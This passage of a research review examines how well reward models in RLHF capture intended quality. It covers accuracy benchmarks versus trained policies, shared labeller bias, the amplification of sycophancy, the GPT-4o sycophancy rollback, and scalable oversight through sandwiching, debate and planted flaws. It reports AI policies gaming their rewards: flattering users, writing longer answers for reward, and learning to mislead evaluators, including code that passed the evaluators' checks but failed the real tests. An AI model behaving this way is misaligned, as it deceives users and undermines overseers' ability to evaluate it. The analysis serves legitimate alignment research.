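| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Four of the nine policies rated below the untrained model, but their intervals overlap with its interval, so training on these reward models may have made no difference. The ratings also span only 44 points, which means users would prefer the top policy to the bottom one about 56% of the time. The smaller of the two InternLM2 models produced a clearly better policy than the larger one, even though it had lower accuracy.

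Accuracy on PPE's crowd votes was the best predictor of the ratings, and Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the ratings. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Scoring reward models by their weakest categories instead of their average raised the correlation to as much as 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

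The design favours crowd votes as a predictor, because most of the training prompts came from the same collection of Chatbot Arena conversations as the benchmark, and Arena users also judged the final policies. The result shows that agreement with Arena users predicts which policies they will prefer. A reward model that shared those users' mistakes would score well on the benchmark and also produce a popular policy. DPO is also an easy test, because each reward model scored only answers from the policy before this training, not answers from the policy as it changed.

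### A plateau in PPO

Malik and colleagues ran both kinds of test for RewardBench 2. For best-of-N, they used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks, then selected the highest-scoring answer with each of 113 reward models. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

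They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. Stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference, and results on the seven tests no longer correlated well even with each other. The 0.87 therefore applies when many of the answers are bad.

The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. Before training, the model's average was 54.1.

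| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones built from Tulu models | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three bad ones built from Tulu models | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, with training data from a different source | 65.8, 67.1 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |

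The bad reward models, which were trained on deliberately reversed labels, produced worse policies than the nine good ones. Among the good models, a gap of almost 19 points in benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5.

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and were the best at picking from 16 answers, but PPO on them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. One of them shares its training data, learning rate and number of epochs with two of the Tulu-based models. It scored about 10 points higher than those two on RewardBench 2, yet its policy reached only 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for theirs. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model, so even a small mismatch in lineage can matter. Malik and colleagues found that the gap persisted with a smaller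 KL penalty, and that the pattern was the same when they measured accuracy with RM-Bench, PPE or the original RewardBench.

They reported the best checkpoint from each run, not the last. This is a sensible way to choose a policy, but it hides any decline later in training. Policies trained on two reward models on the plateau could reach the same peak and then behave very differently if training continued.

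### Can a more accurate reward model be worse?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers' relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers saved each reward model at many points in its training, which gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all three tasks, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models.

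This is weak evidence for a paradox. The models that graded the policies were only 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, about the same as the best reward models under test, and the listed settings show a single random seed. With noisy results, the best policy is also likely to come from a moderately accurate reward model by chance, because there are many of those and only one most accurate model. If accuracy had no real effect, the best policy among those trained with 20 reward models would come from one of the 19 less accurate models 95% of the time.

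The proposed explanation is not consistent across tasks either. The reward model used to train the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate reward model for relevance, higher but less varied rewards for factuality, and lower but more varied rewards for completeness. The spread of rewards may well matter, since Razin and colleagues argue that training is slow when all the answers a policy is likely to give get similar scores, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

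In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar reversal with newer models. As the gold reward, they used a 32-billion-parameter judge they had trained on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as better. This judge agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. "Thinking" judges learned by reinforcement learning and wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, while "answer-only" judges learned to give the verdict directly.

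The thinking judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. But story-writing policies trained with the answer-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the thinking judge.

The trained thinking judge's policy also declined from its peak, to a rating of 501 by the end of the measured run. An untrained thinking judge's policy was rated 542 at the same point, even though that judge agreed with the gold judge on only 60.0% of pairs, compared with 83.2% for the trained one. A developer who looked only at final ratings would have preferred the much less accurate judge. But the trained judge's policy had the higher peak, so when to stop training mattered as much as which judge to use.

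The comparison between the two kinds of judge may be biased, because the gold judge is an answer-only model trained by the same method as the smaller answer-only judges. If those judges inherited its mistakes, it would give high scores to policies that exploit those mistakes. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues note that the study compares two whole training recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

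*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general reasoning models, compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters in the same RLHF recipe. The policy trained with the largest reward model scored best on Arena-Hard, but a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a higher Arena-Hard score. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. The report concludes that a reward model's vulnerability to such exploitation matters more than its benchmark accuracy. Lai and colleagues similarly found that their paired judges had nearly equal accuracy but produced policies of different quality.

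### How weak is "weak"?

Correlations of 0.61 and 0.75 would count as fairly strong in many fields, though Wen and colleagues call theirs weak. The Kendall correlations are easier to interpret. They imply that the more accurate of two reward models also produces the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO. These rates are much better than chance, but accuracy is still a poor basis for a single expensive decision.

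The correlations from other studies are less certain than they look. Frick and colleagues' 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and the true relationship could be slight or nearly perfect. A single model can also change the correlation substantially. The published accuracies on PPE's checkable questions have a correlation of about 0.60 with the Elo ratings, but this falls to about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

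Frick and colleagues also looked for the most predictive of many metrics. For the crowd votes alone, they report seven metrics in each of seven categories. If all 49 were independent noise, the best would typically reach a correlation of around 0.7 across nine reward models. The real metrics overlap heavily, which makes such a high correlation less likely to arise by chance, and accuracy was an obvious candidate before the comparison. But the 0.77 correlation still needs confirmation on reward models that were not used to choose the metric. The same caution applies to any claim that a new benchmark predicts policies better than its rivals, such as the one Ma and colleagues make for Personalized RewardBench.

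The range of reward models in a study can change the answer completely. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result, calculated from Malik and colleagues' published figures, depends on which of their 17 reward models are included:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Good models of the same lineage | 9 | −0.26 |
| The same nine and the three bad ones | 12 | 0.88 |
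| All except the three bad ones | 14 | −0.72 |
| All | 17 | 0.72 |

Including three reward models that no developer would use is enough to change the correlation from −0.72 to 0.72. The correlation of −0.26 is too close to zero to mean much with nine data points. Frick and colleagues selected reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and the resulting narrow range of scores probably also contributes to the benchmark's negative correlation in their study.

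More reward models don't always mean more independent evidence. Malik and colleagues trained many of their 113 models themselves, from a few base models and two main datasets. If all 113 were independent, the interval around their 0.87 would be only 0.82 to 0.91. Wen and colleagues' 90 pairings come from only ten reward models, which all differ in the same artificial way. When they instead varied the amount of training data, accuracy predicted best-of-N results less well than when they varied model size.

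The gold reward also limits all of these studies. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, regret measures how well one reward model substitutes for another. If the benchmark's labels and the gold reward share the same errors, the correlation will overstate how well the benchmark predicts intended quality. If the gold reward has separate errors, the correlation will usually be too low. Malik and colleagues partly avoid this problem by grading policies on tests that mostly have checkable answers, but such tests cover only part of what people want from a chatbot.

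### Accuracy as a filter

The best argument for accuracy benchmarks is that they are useful if they expose bad reward models, even if they can't rank the leading ones. Malik and colleagues describe high accuracy as a prerequisite for good RLHF but not a guarantee of it. Their results for three bad reward models support this, as do Raychev and colleagues' results for answer-only judges. Training the answer-only judge raised its accuracy and roughly doubled the policy's peak rating, from 476 to 961.

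Filtering is also quick, since RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. The right threshold is less clear. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the policies became noticeably worse somewhere between reward model scores of 50 and 41 on the benchmark. A developer who rejected every reward model below 60 would have discarded the one that produced the best policy. These numbers apply to one policy and one training recipe, and nobody has shown that they hold elsewhere.

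No score threshold would have filtered out the Llama-based reward models, which scored highest. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using the ranking differently for best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, a developer can reasonably download a top-ranked reward model. For PPO, they advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own lineage.

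## When human labels depart from the intended quality

Accuracy benchmarks and studies of trained policies all treat some label or gold reward as correct. If that label or reward is wrong in a consistent direction, a reward model can pass every test by reproducing the error.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. The labellers pick the same answer as a pharmacist would on 900 pairs, and on the other 100 they prefer a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model that copies the labellers exactly has a pairwise accuracy of 100% against their labels, but it picks the wrong answer on 100 pairs. One that matches the pharmacist every time scores 90%, so a developer who goes by accuracy will choose the worse model. The wrong answers in those 100 pairs also share a confident tone, which a policy trained with that model can learn to use on any prompt.

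### Random slips and shared bias

Some wrong labels are random slips, such as when a labeller misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. Others come from a bias that most labellers share. Collecting more labels corrects the slips but not the bias. The table gives the chance that a majority vote picks the wrong answer in two invented cases.

| Labels per pair | Each labeller slips at random 20% of the time | Each labeller has a 60% chance of preferring the confident wrong answer |
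|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% |

Fitting a reward model has a similar effect to voting. With enough data, the model scores the right answer 1.4 points higher if the label errors are random slips, but scores the wrong answer 0.4 points higher if they come from the shared bias. In a benchmark, random slips make a good reward model look worse than it is, while shared bias makes a bad one look better than it is.

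Labellers who make the same mistake agree with each other, so measuring agreement won't expose a shared bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) discuss one possible source of such bias: stressful or distressing work might gradually change which answers labellers prefer. The effect would average out like other noise if labellers' moods varied independently around a stable norm, but no amount of averaging would remove it if strained labellers supplied much of the data and strain always pushed them the same way. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot answers.

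### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides direct evidence that a confident tone hides errors. Hosking and colleagues had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers cautious and uncertain and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked about 300 of the answers themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

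| Instruction to the language model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. A reward model trained to match the crowdworkers' accuracy judgments would therefore give the highest scores to the least accurate style.

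The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 59 answers per row, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, which may have made them stricter with assertive answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

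In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error and another to rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A refusal is obvious, but a false claim affects the rating only if the rater notices it. As an attention check, the researchers included answers to the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts separately. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of details.

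Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall rating. That doesn't prove that raters reward tone, because better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison of error rates is stronger evidence, since the researchers varied the tone deliberately.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A slight preference among labellers can become a nearly fixed habit in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Their theory starts from the standard RLHF objective, which maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence. If all answers that agree with the user have one score and all answers that correct the user have another, the best policy under this objective satisfies

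$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\text{gap}/\lambda}$$

where the gap is the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's.

Suppose a parent insists that 360 milligrams of paracetamol is safe for a 12-kilogram child, and 60% of labellers prefer an answer that agrees. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the agreeing answer about 0.4 points higher. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the best policy agrees 27% of the time at λ = 1, 65% at λ = 0.2, and 99.9% at λ = 0.05. A real training run moves toward this optimum but may stop well before reaching it.

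Best-of-N has a similar effect. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correcting one, picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples gives an agreeing answer 97% of the time.

Scores vary among answers that agree with the user and among answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues show that under light optimisation, whether sycophancy rises depends only on the difference between the two groups' average scores. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make sycophancy rise even when correcting answers score higher on average. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

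They also argue that a starting model confident in the truth is almost immune. That is true under light optimisation, but at λ = 0.05 the formula predicts that a model that agrees in 1 of 10,000 answers will end up agreeing in 25% of them. PPO might never reach that rate, because it can't reinforce an answer that the policy doesn't sample.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. The change is a penalty on agreement, and it does not reduce the sycophancy the starting model already had.

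*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers can't express everything a labeller values. More data won't correct a bias that labellers share, so the paper is right about that case. But the choice format can't be the whole explanation, since a pharmacist given the same two answers would pick the right one.

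### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

If a policy learns to exploit labellers' weaknesses, the people who later evaluate it may have the same weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

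The researchers trained the question-answering policy with two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the policy earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. Evaluators had 3 minutes per question and could see the passage, or 10 minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. Each comparison used 250 questions.

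| Task and reward | Approval of answers | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | False-positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | Up 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | Up 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

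The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, calculated on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training. The policies' correctness barely changed. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, which is worse than chance.

Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions for both the starting and the trained policy, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. In one example, the trained policy's program passed all the tests its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The starting policy's program passed 58.3%, and its clearer layout made the error easier to find.

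Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 before giving them to the policy. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage. In a rerun of the original set-up, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

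Chandna and colleagues then fixed these problems and repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so it must also have depended on the older model or the prompt.

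Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies also shorten inputs to save computing power, and say they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read it.

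The second argument has some force, because a labeller who can't check an answer is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the passage. But the policy usually couldn't see the relevant text either, so it had no way to become more accurate and could raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive. The study is therefore good evidence that a policy trained without any reward for being right can learn to fool people who try hard to check it, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the policy has enough information to be right.

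*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received a perfect rating of 5 from the evaluator, which the paper gives as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often misled with literally true statements. The fact that ratings and misleading language rose together doesn't establish that one caused the other.

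### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case outside the laboratory involves user reactions rather than paid raters' labels. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

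The update included fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

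Before OpenAI launched the new model, automated tests of its ability and behaviour generally looked good, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the positive results, despite the testers' impressions.

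The user trial partly measured the same thing as the new reward signal, so it was not a fully independent check. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users enjoy agreement, a policy trained on their ratings will probably do well in a trial judged by their ratings. The expert testers were a more independent check because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

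The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before launch.

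OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures for how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings were the main cause. It does show that a model can pass a large company's tests and still have an obvious flaw.

### When approval is part of quality

Pleasing the user is often the purpose of an answer. If someone asks for a joke and laughs, no expert needs to confirm that it was funny, and the same is largely true of a name for a cat or the style of a birthday poem. For these tasks, a reward model that predicts approval comes close to measuring intended quality, and calling the labels biased would just replace the user's taste with someone else's.

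Approval is a poorer guide to quality when the user could later learn something that would change their mind. A parent who likes the answer with the double dose of paracetamol would stop liking it if a pharmacist explained the error. Someone who likes a program when they first read it may change their mind after running it. In such cases, a rating given after use is much more informative than one given on first reading, though it can still miss a rare bug or a harm that nobody traces back to the answer.

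Emotional support and personal advice are harder because the user's feelings are part of the goal. A person who froze during a presentation may need comfort, so an answer that feels cold fails in one respect. But an answer that encourages the same person to resign that evening might get a thumbs-up at the time and cause regret a week later. OpenAI said that by 2025 people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so the difference between immediate and later approval affects many conversations.

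Disapproval may be more informative than approval. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user can easily spot a refusal or an answer to the wrong question, but the absence of a complaint doesn't mean the facts are right.

### When no single label is right

Labellers sometimes disagree because their preferences differ, not because one of them made a mistake. Oprea and Bâra point out that some annotators value detailed explanations, and that some want a strict refusal where others prefer a helpful redirection. The labels for such pairs depend on who judged them. This disagreement partly explains the low ceiling on accuracy for crowd votes.

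Training treats a split in taste the same way it treats a bias. In the earlier example, where labellers split 60 to 40 between brief and full answers, the brief answer scored about 0.4 points higher. If users split the same way and the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time, the best policy at λ = 0.05 gives the brief answer more than 99.9% of the time. The reward model has described the population correctly, but 40% of users almost never get the kind of answer they want. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, writing that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

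Giving the same labellers more time and the means to check facts can help distinguish error from legitimate disagreement. If they come to agree, the original split came mostly from error. If they remain divided over how much detail they want, there is probably no error to correct. This test isn't conclusive, because experts can also disagree about unsettled questions of fact. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for language generation, warns that different groups of experts may not agree.

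The majority view among labellers may also differ from the majority view among users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review studies which found that annotators' beliefs and identities influenced what they labelled as toxic, and that language datasets and models best matched the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Hiring more labellers from the same groups would measure those groups' preferences more precisely, but it wouldn't make the labels more representative of users. As one alternative, they mention jury learning, which keeps dissenting views separate so that developers can decide whose judgement should count for a given task. Another is to train a model to predict individual annotators' labels, which can work better than majority voting on subjective tasks.

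Many pairs involve both a factual error and a difference in taste. In the paracetamol example, labellers could reasonably disagree about whether the answer should be brief or reassuring, but not about whether 360 milligrams is within the limit. A single label for the "better" answer combines both judgements. If labellers were asked about the dose and the style separately, a developer could correct the dose labels using a pharmacist's judgement and leave the style to the user.

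## What could show that a reward captures a hard-to-measure goal

A pharmacist can check a dose of paracetamol in a minute, but nobody can check long-term advice that quickly. Suppose a 35-year-old asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job and spend three years training as a nurse. No label for this question is both available and trustworthy. The user can rate the answer the same evening, but that rating mostly reflects how the answer felt to read. Their view ten years later would be more trustworthy, but it would come too late to train a reward model, and nobody would know how the other choice would have turned out.

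In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) explains why such goals matter. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many arguments and keep the ones that work, but trial and error can't help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping someone live a good life.

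Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between progress on measurable goals and progress on hard-to-measure ones, because it can search far more strategies for the measurable goals. People can repair a bad proxy while they still understand what has gone wrong, but he argues that the problems will eventually become too hard for people to understand. He presents this as what failure would look like, not as the most likely future. In the comments, he writes that people avoid catastrophe in his median outcome.

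### Four premises

The claim that a reward captures a goal depends on four premises.

| Premise | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward agrees with the labels where people have checked | High accuracy on new pairs, with the same ranking after a change of wording | Accuracy near chance, or verdicts that flip with the formatting |
| Those labels reflect the goal | Slow expert review, known flaws and later outcomes all agree with the labels | Experts or outcomes overturn many labels in the same direction |
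| The agreement extends to cases nobody can check | A reward trained on easy cases stays accurate on hard ones with hidden answers | Accuracy collapses on harder cases, or the reward turns out to follow a cue that merely accompanied quality |
| The agreement survives optimization | Independently measured quality keeps rising as the policy trains | The reward rises while that quality falls |

If each of the four premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole claim would have a 66% chance. Accuracy benchmarks and robustness tests provide evidence about agreement with the labels. Studies that train a policy provide evidence about optimization, which needs its own test because a reward model with low average error can still produce a policy with high regret. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent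 criteria stagnates or declines, and they propose evaluating the policy's ability separately from the accuracy of its feedback.

Career advice has no independent measure of quality that a developer could track during training. The developer would first have to find labels that reflect the goal and show that the reward still works in cases without labels. Most research on hard-to-measure goals therefore concerns these two requirements.

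### Non-expert raters and hidden answers

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to study labels from people who can't fully judge the work. Researchers pick a task on which a model is "sandwiched" between two groups of people, doing better than one and worse than the other. The less capable group then tries to match the more capable group's judgement. For example, people who can't code might supervise a coding model, or people who know only one of two languages might supervise a translator. Researchers hide the experts' answers until the end, then use them to find mistakes the non-experts couldn't see.

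In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in which non-experts could chat with an unreliable language model. One task used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other used questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

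| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four assisted non-experts | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Chatting with the model closed just over half of the gap between non-experts and experts on exam questions, and nearly two thirds on the stories. The participants learned to cross-examine the model. Some asked it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions. Others asked for a quotation from the story that they could look up.

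The raters' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. On exam questions, their average confidence went from 54% without the model to 80% with it. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on the stories. Real oversight would have no hidden answers to reveal those errors, so the raters would have only their confidence to rely on.

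The set-up was also favourable. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five people in each group for doing too well alone, because the design requires people who need the help.

Later trials give more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Its five human experiments had 507 participants in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

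Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate clearly made judges more accurate than they were beforehand, but it may not have made them better than chance (50%). The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a 95% interval of about 47% to 67% around the 57.6%.

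Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related subtopic that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a benefit that transfers, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

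An AI system that is usually right is particularly hard to supervise. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human oversight, found it difficult to help judges who could already see such a system's output. Raters' performance can also drift for reasons unrelated to assistance, so *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared nine kinds of AI assistance with a newly collected unassisted baseline and used different raters for each condition.

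Researchers can also put a weaker model in the non-expert's place. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a weak judge label a stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems as right or wrong. They used hidden tests or solutions to determine whether the labels were correct. The stronger model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution being judged.

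Adding the critic improved the judge's labels in three of five model pairings, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Rebuttals added no measurable improvement, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking whether a critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge will verify its claims, before relying on it. They present transfer to tasks such as creative writing as an untested hypothesis.

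All these designs need a source of correct answers. For the would-be nurse, a careers adviser would be a better judge than a stranger, but advisers disagree, and few learn how their advice turned out.

### Planted flaws

Planting a flaw in a copy of an answer gives a trustworthy label of which version is worse, without anyone having to judge the whole answer. An editor can replace one correct tax rate in a 20-page retirement plan with a wrong one and know that the edited plan is worse, even if no reader would find the change. The original plan may have other faults, but both versions share them.

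McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). People inserted bugs into code, and a language model learned to write critiques that pointed them out. Elasky and colleagues note that model-written critiques help people find flaws but also report problems that don't exist.

A test therefore has to count false alarms as well as misses. *EduPanel* (2026) does this when testing whether experts notice bad AI advice. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan rated teaching videos without AI scores, then rated them again with AI scores on the screen. The researchers had secretly changed some of those scores by at least two points. Another 80 AI scores, all correct, served as the comparison. The researchers excluded cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This makes the test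 fair but also removes the cases most like career advice.

Suppose a developer plants 200 flaws in retirement plans, each of them one wrong tax rate, and the reward model scores the flawed version below the original every time. If its true miss rate for such flaws were $p$, it would catch all 200 with probability $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

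$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1.5\%$$

So the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1.5%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 2.4%, and lowering it to 0.1% would require catching about 3,000 flaws without a miss.

The calculation assumes the 200 flaws are independent draws from all flaws of the kind being tested. If the editor made them from ten templates and the reward model treats all flaws from one template alike, the test has only ten independent results, and the limit rises to 26%.

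The limit also applies only to wrong tax rates. A plan can have correct rates and still ignore the user's wish to retire near a sick parent. Suppose 70% of the flaws in real plans resemble the planted ones and 30% are of this other kind, which the reward model misses half the time. Even if it caught every wrong tax rate, it would still miss 15% of all flaws. Optimization could raise that figure, because a policy loses much more reward for wrong tax rates than for neglecting what the user wants. The flaws that the test left out would then make up a larger share of the total.

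### From easy problems to hard ones

Another design keeps the hard cases out of training and uses them as the test. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. They gave their models solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Their reward models learned to judge the individual steps of a solution, its final answer, or both.

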